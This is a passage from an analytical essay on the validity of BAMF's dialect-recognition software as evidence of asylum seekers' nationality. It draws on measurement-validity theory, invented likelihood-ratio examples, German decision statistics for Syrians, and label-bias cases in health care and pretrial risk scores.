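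Most of these errors are not counted in the score when the labels are broad. Feng and colleagues reached an accuracy of 94.2 per cent with five classes (Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi, Peninsular and Standard Arabic), though they had not yet tested their models across different kinds of recording. They had no Iraqi class, so the result is little guide to how well the models would separate Levantine from Iraqi Arabic. That boundary matters for applicants from eastern Syria, where many people's speech resembles that of Iraq. Errors at such a boundary mainly affect people who live near it, and an average accuracy for all Arabic speakers can hide them.

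The boundary is even harder to draw when two labels name closely related forms of one language. Feng and colleagues' model classified 17.1 per cent of Urdu recordings as Hindi and 12.5 per cent of Hindi recordings as Urdu. BAMF faces a similar difficulty with Farsi and Dari, both forms of Persian.

Mark Liberman has doubts about separating spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto. He told AlgorithmWatch that there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect, and that, as he understands it, the standard forms of Dari and Pashto are not strongly established. His argument is more convincing for Farsi and Dari than for Pashto, a separate language that Persian speakers cannot normally understand without learning it. The official rate for Farsi and Dari, 73 per cent, suggests that the software detects some difference between them, but more than one test recording in four did not get the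 expected label. One would expect such errors if the two differ on average but have no sharp boundary.

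## What makes a label a valid measure of something else?

Better dialect labels would help a classifier identify how a person speaks. Whether such a label can stand in for her nationality is a question about measurement. Psychologists have argued over such questions since at least the 1950s, because they can't directly observe much of what they study, such as intelligence or anxiety. A questionnaire score records a person's answers, as "Levantine" records a way of speaking. Inferring anything else from either one requires an argument.

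### A network of predictions

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a psychologist should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the four kinds of validity the committee distinguished. Predictive and concurrent validity both compare the test with a criterion, which is something the investigator accepts as the true answer. The criterion comes later for predictive validity, such as exam results a year after the test, and at about the same time for concurrent validity, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the field it covers. Construct validity applies when no criterion or body of content is fully adequate.

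Suppose, in their example, that students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means there is no such pattern.) An investigator who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret the correlation further. But if she says the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone may object that it measures academic ambition, and she then needs other evidence. For example, scores might also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern would fit anxiety much better than ambition.

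Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind such predictions a nomological network, a system of laws linking the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong or the study may have been badly designed. A very high correlation can also count against a test. An intelligence question whose answers correlated at 0.95 with age among primary school children would be suspect, because it would mostly measure age. Similarly, if dialect software's labels perfectly matched the nationality in people's passports along a border where neighbours speak alike, one would suspect that it had learned to tell the two countries' telephone networks apart.

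A measure of nationality is easier to validate than a measure of anxiety, because state records, where available, would normally be an adequate criterion. Risk of persecution has no such criterion, so a measure of it would need construct validation. Socialisation falls between the two. Where someone lived at each age is a matter of fact, but analysts have to decide how long a stay must be, and at what age, before it counts.

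Cronbach and Meehl also give two practical rules. First, a claim of validity is unsubstantiated unless the evidence is public, so that other scientists can criticise it. Second, until there is good evidence that a test is valid, it can at best suggest things about a person for other evidence to confirm, and nobody should base a final decision on it. As written, BAMF's policy of treating DIAS results as hints follows the second rule, but BAMF broke the first by not publishing the 2024 evaluation.

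Psychologists have often not met this standard. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes moving away from such networks and treating validating a test and evaluating a theory as separate tasks.

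### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this programme into a procedure. They observed that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure honesty, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. To separate the two influences, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

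Two measures of the same trait should agree even if they use very different methods, and such agreement is evidence of convergent validity. They should also agree more closely with each other than with measures of other traits, which is evidence of discriminant validity. On this account, reliability and validity lie on one scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, and agreement becomes stronger evidence of validity as the methods differ more.

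Real data often failed these tests. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word test. The word test was very unreliable, which explains some of the gap. Still, the ratings seem to have mainly reflected the children's general opinion of each classmate.

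Agreement with a dialect result is stronger evidence of where someone is from when it comes from a more independent source. Getting the same DIAS result repeatedly for one woman shows only reliability, because the method is the same each time. A linguist who also hears Levantine Arabic adds some support, but still relies on the woman's speech, so a childhood in exile could mislead both the linguist and the software. A school certificate or a former neighbour's testimony would be more independent evidence of her origin.

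To show discriminant validity, BAMF would need evidence that the output depends on dialect rather than on the telephone line, the speaker's age or the way she talks to officials. The research model that apparently associated the sound of television with Standard Arabic lacked this validity because it had learned something about the recording method.

### Does validity belong to a test or to its use?

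According to Cronbach and Meehl, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support one inference and not another. In 1989, the American psychologist Samuel Messick extended this idea to actions, defining validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". Borsboom (2017) quotes this definition in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* in order to reject it. Because Messick's definition covers what people do with a score as well as what they conclude from it, the judgement also involves values and social consequences. Messick did not think that a harmful result automatically makes a test invalid. He was concerned with harm that comes from a flaw in the measurement, for example when pupils fail a mathematics test because they read slowly.

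Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, made this approach easier to apply. He asks the people who use a score to write down every claim between the test performance and the decision, and then to find evidence for each, especially the most doubtful. The usual steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For DIAS they would be roughly these:

- Scoring: the software correctly identifies the dialect in this recording.
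- Generalisation: the woman would get the same result on another day, talking about something else.
- Extrapolation: her speech shows where she grew up, and this shows her nationality.
- Decision: an official who knows the result will handle her case better.

A recognition rate of 85 per cent is evidence for the first claim. It offers some support for the second if the test recordings were varied enough, but none for the other two.

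In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) think that this whole tradition went wrong. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Validity is then a property of the test and does not depend on how people judge the evidence. Borsboom's thesis (online copy dated 2017) contains an earlier, longer version of the argument. It distinguishes validity, which a test has or lacks, from validation, the research people do to find out whether a test is valid.

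One thing can correlate with another without being a valid measure of it. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the same electrical discharge and how far away it is. Either can be used to predict the other, but an instrument that measures thunder doesn't measure lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales don't measure height. Correlations also vary with the group being studied, so a valid measure can fail to correlate with what it measures. Among rods of exactly equal length, a ruler's readings cannot correlate with length, even though the ruler measures every rod correctly.

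Borsboom also invents a "number test" that asks people to write down any number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure nothing" is well supported, so it is a valid interpretation of an invalid test. This is a fair objection to a definition that covers every possible interpretation, but it has little force against Messick and Kane, who are interested in the claims people actually make when they use a test.

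A more serious objection is that the qualities Messick combines can conflict. Suppose a medical school selects students by an intelligence test that measures equally well in two ethnic groups. Predicting their later performance as accurately as possible may still require different pass marks, say 115 for one group and 120 for the other, which many people would consider unfair. The school has to choose between accuracy and equal treatment, and calling both "validity" does not help it choose.

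### Dialect as a measure of nationality

None of these authors discusses asylum, but their theories have fairly clear implications for it. By the causal definition, dialect can be a valid measure of socialisation, because growing up in Aleppo rather than Cairo causes people to speak differently. It isn't a measure of nationality, because giving a child a different passport would not normally change how she talks. Dialect and nationality usually go together because both depend on the family's history, but the correlation breaks down for families that moved.

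One problem with the causal definition is that Borsboom and colleagues do not require the effect to be large. If a country keeps stateless children out of its schools, they may learn less of the standard language than their neighbours, and citizenship would then have a small effect on speech. Read literally, the definition would make dialect a valid measure of citizenship in that country. Borsboom partly answers this in his thesis, where he says that a good test lets through the effect of the intended attribute and blocks the effects of others. Dialect would do badly by that standard, because nearly all the variation in it would still come from something other than citizenship.

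For Messick and Kane, what an official does with the result matters more than whether dialect measures nationality. An official could be justified in using a DIAS result to prepare interview questions but not to refuse an application. Even a strong correlation between dialect and nationality would support only certain uses, and only while the mix of applicants stayed the same.

Borsboom's causal definition better explains why dialect evidence fails for people who grew up in exile, but Kane's approach is more useful to an asylum office. Officials are entitled to rely on good evidence even if it is not a measurement in Borsboom's sense. But an official who relies on a correlation needs to know how strong it is among the applicants concerned.

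### Validity in machine learning

According to Guerdan and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas from the social sciences to machine learning in 2021. They argued that fairness is a construct that statistical formulas capture only imperfectly. A developer who shows that a program meets one such formula still has to show that the formula matches what people mean by fairness. In 2023 Amanda Coston and colleagues raised similar concerns about risk assessment tools like those courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

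Held-out tests can miss such problems, so Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. An algorithm should predict the intended outcome, or an acceptable proxy for it, better than it predicts an outcome it is not meant to predict. For instance, a tool for diagnosing depression should not be better at identifying people with chronic pain than people with depression.

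Coston distinguishes this from a test of fairness. When developers find that a program makes more errors for one group than for another, they often retrain it with a penalty for the difference. Retraining this way does not fix a program that predicts the wrong quantity. Its developers have to reconsider how they defined the task, and possibly whether anyone should be trying to make the prediction at all.

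Even a valid and accurate prediction may do no good. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) want researchers to treat introducing a prediction tool as a change of policy, and to compare the results with what the organisation would otherwise have done. They cite a large trial in which some employment caseworkers received a program's recommendations about which scheme would help each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so their quality can have made little difference. For DIAS, the comparison would be with interviews that officials prepare without a dialect result, or with a linguist's report. This focus on results is close to Messick's interest in consequences, though Borsboom would consider it a question about policy, not validity.

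### Five ways a label can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a label comes to differ from its target. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Besides the target Y\* and the label Y, it contains three things:

- X, the information available to the model
- Z, further information that only the human decision-maker has, such as an applicant's answers in an interview
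- D, the decision, which may combine a human judgement with the model's prediction

X and Z both influence the decision, D. If the decision also changes the outcome, shown by an arrow from D to Y and Y\*, all five of their sources of bias can arise. Otherwise, only outcome measurement error, their name for label bias, can.

Dialect and nationality belong to the simpler type, because an official's decision doesn't change how an applicant speaks or which state regards her as its citizen. In Guerdan and colleagues' terms, using "Levantine" as a stand-in for "Syrian" involves only outcome measurement error.

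Risk of persecution is much harder to measure. An asylum office might want to train a model on the records of past applicants to predict who would suffer persecution if returned. The first difficulty is again outcome measurement error. The records may contain reported arrests, but some arrests are not persecution, and persecution can take other forms.

The other four sources are easier to see with invented figures. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 would suffer persecution if returned. Officials protect 500 people, including 280 of the 300, and return the other 500, of whom 20 suffer persecution. Write H = 1 for a person who would suffer persecution on return. Then

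- P(H = 1) = 300/1,000 = 30 per cent
- P(H = 1 | returned) = 20/500 = 4 per cent

The office needs a model of the 30 per cent, but its data can show only the 4 per cent. Nobody finds out what would have happened to the people the office protected. Guerdan and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. It also affects courts, which can observe whether a defendant is arrested again only if a judge has released him.

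The persecution rate in the data is 4 per cent, rather than the true 30 per cent, because officials returned the people who seemed safest, which is selection bias. Missing outcomes would distort the rate less if officials had chosen the 500 people at random. About 150 of them would then have suffered persecution, and the rate in the data would be about 30 per cent.

Developers can sometimes correct for selection by comparing people whose recorded details are alike. This fails if officials also relied on unrecorded information related to risk, a problem called confounding. For example, one woman may have received protection because of a convincing detail in her testimony, while another with the same age, home town and religion did not. The two look identical in the data, though their risks differ.

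Finally, protection prevents the harm that the model is supposed to predict. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. If the office recorded everyone it had protected as unharmed, the apparent risk would fall to 20 in 1,000, and the groups that had received the most protection would look the safest.

An office could use past asylum decisions as the label, so that no decided case would be missing one. The model would then learn to predict officials' decisions, including the mistaken ones.

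A problem like selective labels can even affect the test of a nationality proxy, because the decision on an application can affect whether anyone confirms the person's nationality, though it doesn't change the nationality itself. A state may confirm that someone is its citizen when another country asks for travel papers to return her, which happens to people whose applications have failed. We could learn little from those confirmations about applicants who received protection.

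Much research on combining human and machine judgement ignores these problems. Guerdan and colleagues list five recent methods for dividing work between people and models, all of which assume the label and the target are the same.

### The evidence for dialect labels

The table applies reliability and the main facets of validity to the use of a DIAS label as evidence of origin. Where an entry is marked "unclear", the unpublished 2024 evaluation may contain relevant results.

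| Facet | What would count as evidence | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One person gets the same label on different days, telephones and topics | Unclear |
| Content validity | The labels and training recordings cover the dialects that applicants speak | Partly: five Arabic labels, with none for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic |
| Convergent validity | The label agrees with experts, and with evidence other than speech | Agreement with experts on Arabic dialects is about 80 to 87 per cent; agreement with other evidence is unclear |
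| Discriminant validity | The label depends on dialect more than on the line, the speaker's age or the setting | Unclear for DIAS; some research models failed on unfamiliar recordings |
| Criterion validity | Among people of known nationality, each label goes with the expected countries | Unclear for DIAS; a Dutch amnesty allowed a small test of human analysts |
| Causal validity (Borsboom) | Differences in the attribute cause differences in speech that the software detects | Well supported for socialisation in general; doubtful for nationality |
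| Consequences | Officials make fewer mistakes with the label than without it, including for people raised in exile | Unclear; in 2018 the government did not know how many unfavourable results had ended in refusal |

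## How much is lost between a correct dialect and a correct answer?

No published figures show how often each DIAS label occurs with each nationality. A calculation with invented numbers can still show how strong such evidence is likely to be, and why many conclusions about nationality would be wrong even if the software recognised every dialect correctly.

### From dialect to nationality

Suppose an official flags an applicant whenever the software's dialect doesn't fit the country she named. To find out what a flag is worth, we need to know how often it happens to people who really come from that country and how often to people who don't. For any nationality,

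P(flag | nationality) = Σ P(flag | dialect) × P(dialect | nationality)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the dialects. The first factor describes the software. It is the share of a dialect's speakers who get a flag, and tests on labelled recordings can estimate it. The second factor is the share of a country's applicants who speak that dialect, and no test of the software can supply it.

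The derivation groups Syrian applicants by dialect, counting each person under one dialect only. The share who speak dialect d and get a flag is P(flag | d, Syrian) × P(d | Syrian), and adding these shares across dialects gives the exact share of Syrians who are flagged. The formula then replaces P(flag | d, Syrian) with P(flag | d), which assumes that nationality affects the output only through dialect. Under that assumption, a Syrian and a Jordanian who both speak Levantine Arabic have the same chance of a flag.

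This can fail for reasons unrelated to how people from each country speak. If most Syrians apply in a noisy arrival centre and most Jordanians in a quiet office, the software will make more errors with the Syrians' speech.

It can also fail if the software has little data on a minority. Many Kurds from Damascus and Aleppo speak Levantine Arabic, some with a Kurdish accent. The software may do worse on them if its training recordings include few such speakers. Kurds made up 23 per cent of first-time Syrian applicants in Germany in 2024 and 40 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the government's answers to Left Party members in the Bundestag's *Asylpraxis im Umgang mit syrischen Geflüchteten und Fragen zu einer möglichen Rückkehr* (2026). BAMF says it uses DIAS only on people who speak one of the dialects it covers. Beck objects on Verfassungsblog that if officials already knew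 how an applicant spoke, they wouldn't need the software.

Other sources of error, such as stammering, can lower the software's accuracy without violating the assumption, as long as they are equally common in each country. The assumption can also fail in the applicants' favour. If most of the Levantine training recordings came from Syrians, the software might recognise the dialect better in Syrians than in Jordanians.

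### A thousand invented applicants

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people who claim to be Syrian, 900 are. Of the Syrians, 85 per cent speak Levantine Arabic, as do half of the others. The classifier is right for 85 per cent of both Levantine speakers and everyone else, and the official flags anyone it labels as non-Levantine.

For the two groups, the formula gives

- P(flag | Syrian) = 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255
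- P(flag | not Syrian) = 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.50

The official therefore flags about 230 of the 900 Syrians and 50 of the 100 others. Of these 280 people, 82 per cent are Syrians who have told the truth.

The classifier got the dialect wrong for only half of the 230 Syrians it flagged. The other 115 do speak something other than Levantine. A perfect classifier would clear the first 115, but it would also flag another 20 Syrians who don't speak Levantine and whom the weaker classifier passed by mistake. In total it would flag 135 Syrians and 50 others, so 73 per cent of the people it flagged would still be Syrian.

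| | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Syrians flagged, of 900 | 230 | 135 |
| Others flagged, of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Syrians among those flagged | 82% | 73% |
| Correct answers if a flag counts as disproof | 72% | 81.5% |
| Correct answers if the official believes everyone | 90% | 90% |

An official who ignored the software and believed everyone would be right more often than one who rejected every claim that a perfect classifier flagged. This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who thought accepting a false claim was worse than rejecting a true one might still prefer to reject the flagged claims, but they would have to consider it at least 2.7 times as bad, because that policy rejects 135 Syrians in order to catch 50 other people. With the weaker classifier, they would have to consider it at least 4.6 times as bad. Anyone who thinks that returning a Syrian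 to danger is the worse mistake has even more reason to prefer believing everyone.

BAMF doesn't allow officials to decide on a DIAS result alone, and the software seems better suited to choosing whom to question more closely. Of the 280 people it flags, 50 are not Syrian, compared with about 28 if an official picked 280 people at random. The other 230 are Syrians who face extra questions about their origin, which is acceptable only if the interviewer is open to believing their answers.

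A result that fits the claim is also weak evidence. The 85 per cent classifier passes about 720 people, 50 of whom are not Syrian. A fitting result therefore reduces the chance that a claim is false from 10 per cent to 7.

### The strength of a flag

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from how common false claims are. Here it compares how often people who are not Syrian get a flag with how often Syrians do:

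P(flag | not Syrian) / P(flag | Syrian)

A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 0.50/0.255, or about 2, for the 85 per cent classifier and by 0.50/0.15, or about 3.3, for the perfect one. The starting odds come from the base rate, which is the share of claims that are false before anyone runs the software. In the example, these odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag from the weaker classifier raises them to about 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18 per cent. A flag from the perfect classifier raises them to about 3.3 to 9, or 27 per cent.

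A flagged claim is more likely false than true only if the classifier flags people who are not Syrian more than 9 times as often as it flags Syrians. An 85 per cent classifier can't do that, whatever dialects people speak. It flags at most 85 per cent of people who are not Syrian and at least 15 per cent of Syrians, so the ratio can't exceed 85/15, or about 5.7. If the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, the limit would be exactly 9.

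The other inputs matter as much as accuracy does:

| Invented situation | Syrians who speak Levantine | Others who speak Levantine | False claims | Ratio, 85% accurate | Ratio, perfect | False claims among those flagged (85% accurate / perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 85% | 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 18% / 27% |
| Many applicants from eastern Syria | 60% | 50% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 11% / 12% |
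| Others mostly from Lebanon and Jordan | 85% | 98% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7% / 1% |
| Others mostly from Egypt and North Africa | 85% | 5% | 10% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 26% / 41% |
| All claim Damascus; others mostly from Egypt and North Africa | 99% | 5% | 10% | 5.2 | 95 | 37% / 91% |
| Half of all claims false | 85% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 66% / 77% |

When the false claims come mostly from Lebanese and Jordanians, a flag is evidence that the person *is* Syrian. Nearly all Lebanese and Jordanians speak Levantine Arabic, so someone who doesn't is more likely to be from eastern Syria. An official who took the flag as a sign of lying would have the evidence backwards. This situation is plausible because people who already sound Syrian can pass as Syrian more easily.

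The evidence is strong when nearly everyone from the claimed place speaks the expected dialect, hardly anyone who might falsely claim to come from there speaks it, and the classifier seldom makes mistakes. The first two conditions hold in the Damascus row, where the ratio is 95 with a perfect classifier but only 5.2 with one that is 85 per cent accurate. A more accurate classifier can therefore make a large difference, but mainly where the claim is narrow and the plausible alternative sounds very different. In the row for eastern Syria, perfect accuracy raises the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.25.

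Other evidence can make up for a weak flag. Multiplying a ratio of 3.3 by a ratio of 3 from an independent source, such as a serious mistake about the applicant's supposed home town, gives about 10, which would just tip the balance in the original example. Multiplying is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among Syrians and among the others. Someone who left Syria as a small child may both sound foreign and know little about her home town, so counting these as two separate signs of lying would exaggerate the case against her.

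### Syrians who speak Mesopotamian Arabic

The example assumes that 15 per cent of Syrian applicants don't speak Levantine Arabic. The real share is unknown, but some Syrians certainly don't. MDWiki's *Syrian Arabic*, which draws on the dialectologist Peter Behnstedt's 1997 atlas of Syria, classes the dialects of Deir ez-Zor and Albu Kamal, two towns on the Euphrates in eastern Syria, as Mesopotamian. Most of Iraq speaks dialects from the same group. Other Syrians speak Bedouin dialects. *The Syrian Euphrates Dialect in the Deir ez-Zor Governorate* (2022) also treats that province's speech as a distinct dialect to compare with others in Syria.

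For a woman who has lived all her life in Deir ez-Zor, "Iraqi" may be the most accurate of DIAS's five Arabic labels. If the official expects Syrians to speak Levantine Arabic, that correct result will count against her.

An official who knows the region can accept the label "Iraqi" as consistent with a claim to come from Deir ez-Zor. This protects genuine applicants from the east, but an Iraqi can then avoid a flag by naming the same town. No rule for reading the label solves this, because the two applicants may speak in much the same way. To tell them apart, an official would need finer evidence than DIAS provides, such as local features within the Mesopotamian group or the applicant's knowledge of the town.

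The share used in the formula should also be the share among *applicants*, which can be very different from the share in the country's population and changes with who is fleeing. If fighting in the north-east drives more people out, a flag becomes weaker evidence even though the software hasn't changed.

### What the official flag rates can't reveal

In the original example the official flags 28 per cent of the applicants, close to the real share of unfavourable DIAS reports for Syrians in the first half of 2022, which was about 29 per cent. This similarity doesn't confirm the invented inputs, because very different inputs give the same result.

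With the classifier still at 85 per cent accuracy, the official flags 29 per cent of applicants if all of them are Syrian and 80 per cent speak Levantine Arabic. Everyone flagged is then telling the truth. The official also flags 29 per cent if a third of the claims are false, 95 per cent of the Syrians speak Levantine and half of the other applicants do. The same published rate is therefore compatible with no false claims and with one in three, so anyone who cites it as a measure of fraud, or of the software's mistakes, needs information from outside the reports.

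The figures for 2024 are also odd. According to Riemer and colleagues, only 9 per cent of results in the first half of that year failed to support the applicant, yet in 2023 the software had given the wrong dialect for 13 per cent of the Arabic test recordings. If it had made mistakes at the same rate on applicants, and officials had flagged every one, at least 13 per cent of results would have failed to support the applicant even if everyone had told the truth. Perhaps officials accepted some wrong labels as close enough, or the applicants were easier to classify than the test speakers. The records may also be inaccurate, since the government considers them of limited reliability.

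### The same nationality before and after December 2024

Suppose now that the official has solved the first problem and knows for certain that the woman is Syrian. In 2024 this would have all but settled whether she received protection. Of the 77,871 Syrian cases that BAMF decided on their merits that year, it refused 27. (Deciding a case on its merits means examining the need for protection. Other cases end for formal reasons, for example because another European state is responsible.)

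In December 2024 the Assad government fell and BAMF suspended most decisions on Syrians. After it began deciding some cases again, the results were completely different. The percentages here follow from the decision counts in the Bundestag document:

| | Decisions on the merits | Refugee status or constitutional asylum | Subsidiary protection | Ban on deportation | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
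| 2015 | 101,442 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 2016 | 289,159 | 57.6% | 42.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 77,871 | 9.1% | 90.4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 2025 | 10,103 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 94.7% |
| January to June 2026 | 27,343 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 16.0% | 76.6% |

The rule "protect every Syrian" would have matched more than 99.9 per cent of decisions in 2024, but only 5.3 per cent in 2025. Syrian nationality worked as a proxy for danger because one government and one war endangered so many Syrians, and it stopped working when that changed. Until then, a model trained on the old decisions would have had excellent scores on held-out cases.

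Nearly every Syrian received protection, but the legal basis shifted. In 2015 almost all received refugee status, but by 2024 nine in ten received subsidiary protection, which doesn't require a fear of persecution. Much of the shift happened between 2015 and 2016, when Syria was not becoming safer, so it probably had more to do with how BAMF assessed the claims. Being Syrian therefore predicted whether a person would be allowed to stay much better than it predicted whether officials would find that she feared persecution.

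The collapse in 2025 is hard to interpret because BAMF chose which cases to decide. It took up cases that had passed the legal time limit of 21 months and those in which a court had ordered it to act. It also decided the claims of young Sunni Arab men travelling alone, if they had committed crimes or if they had no particular vulnerabilities and could support themselves in Syria. It added women travelling alone and families, again without particular vulnerabilities, only in mid-June 2026. One would expect these people to be at less risk than other Syrians. The protection rates of 5.3 and 23.4 per cent therefore describe the selected cases, and the rise between them may reflect a different selection more than any change in Syria.

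The protection rate also depends on which decisions are counted. The Bundestag's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026) gives two rates for Syrians in 2025, 5.3 per cent of decisions on the merits and 2.1 per cent of all decisions. The government prefers the lower rate for judging people's prospects of staying, because a formal rejection, like one on the merits, usually obliges them to leave. The higher rate is better for estimating danger, because formal decisions don't examine it.

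### Differences among Syrians

Whether someone was Kurdish or Arab made almost no difference to the outcome in 2024, when BAMF refused 8 Kurds and 17 Arabs. In the first half of 2026, it protected 32.7 per cent of the Syrian Kurds whose cases it decided on the merits and 20.2 per cent of the Arabs. Most of this gap came from bans on deportation, which don't require persecution and which 25 per cent of the Kurds and 13 per cent of the Arabs received. Refugee status or constitutional asylum went to 2.6 per cent of the Kurds and 2.4 per cent of the Arabs, so the gap doesn't mean that officials found Kurds much more likely to face persecution.

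These groups may not be representative either. Kurds were 22 per cent of the people whose cases BAMF decided on the merits in those six months, but 36 per cent of those still waiting at the end of June.

A person who already has protection can also lose it. In 2024, BAMF let 97 per cent of the Syrians whose status it reviewed keep their protection. In the first half of 2026 the figure was 77 per cent, again higher for Kurds (84 per cent) than for Arabs (73 per cent). None of the people reviewed had changed nationality since BAMF first protected them. The figures don't describe protected Syrians in general, because BAMF was mainly reviewing offenders, people it considered dangerous and people who had travelled back to Syria.

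All these figures record decisions, and a decision is only a proxy for danger. In the Bundestag document, Left Party members point to BAMF's branch in Eisenhüttenstadt, which protected 60.8 per cent of Afghans when the national average was 93.3 per cent. The branch may have handled somewhat different cases, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so two Afghans facing the same danger may well have received different decisions.

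Officials do not always need to establish a person's nationality before they can protect them. In 2025 BAMF protected 559 people whose nationality it recorded as unresolved, or 41 per cent of the people in that group whose claims it decided on the merits. That was a far higher rate than for people it recorded as Syrian that year.

The change in outcomes may also have affected the first half of the problem by changing how many people falsely claim to be Syrian. When nearly every Syrian received protection, an Iraqi with a weak claim had an obvious reason to pose as one. In 2025 BAMF protected 25 per cent of the Iraqis and 5 per cent of the Syrians whose cases it decided on the merits, so that reason had largely gone. If false claims in the original example fell from 10 to 2 per cent as a result, while the 85 per cent classifier and the dialects stayed the same, 96 per cent of the people whom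 the official flagged would be Syrian.

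## Where else has a model learned the wrong quantity?

Syrian nationality stopped predicting who would get protection in Germany because conditions in Syria changed. In health care, criminal justice and welfare, labels have differed from what they were meant to measure for other reasons, and researchers have sometimes measured the difference.

### Spending in place of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and decide whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one widely used product, which its developers had trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

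Cost is a reasonable first choice, because sick people tend to need more care and insurers record every bill. But spending also depends on whether a patient gets to a doctor. Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Outsiders can seldom examine software like this, but Obermeyer and colleagues had a large hospital's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' medical records and bills. This let them compare each score with the patient's later spending and health.

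The software predicted its label, cost, well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, even though race was not among the inputs. But at the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

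Changing the label had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own model to predict cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in its top 3 per cent were Black. When they trained it to predict the number of active chronic illnesses instead, the share was 26.7 per cent. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in national data on about 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the threshold by 84 per cent.

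The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses, so the true gap may have been larger. The audit partly addresses this by using test results such as blood pressure, which also showed Black patients to be sicker at a given score.

Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in such a programme can raise her costs while improving her health. A model retrained on those costs could mistake a recovering patient for one who is getting worse.

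### When the police help to make the label

American judges often consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. According to Liu and colleagues, over 60 per cent of the US population lives in places that use such tools. The judge wants to know whether the defendant would commit a crime if released, but the training data record only whether the police arrested similar people again.

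An arrest depends on what a person does and on where the police are looking. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite two studies that measured behaviour separately from enforcement. One used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other used mobile phone movements to estimate driving speeds, and found that some neighbourhoods got more speeding tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

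Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that under these conditions, giving a model more information can make it worse. In an invented example, two men have two past arrests each, but one is from a heavily policed area and the other from a lightly policed one. Each man's future offending is halfway between his past offending and an average of 6 offences, which is the same in both areas.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
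|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences this suggests | 4 | 20 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 13 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.3 |

A model that knows where the men live will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who reads this as a prediction of crime will detain the wrong man. If the model didn't know their neighbourhoods, it would give both men the same score, which would predict arrests less accurately but offending more accurately.

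Write Y\* for offending, Y for arrest, N for the neighbourhood and X for the other inputs. For models in which the prediction is linear in N, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out N improves predictions of Y\* if

Cov(Y\*, N | X) and Cov(Y, N | X) have opposite signs.

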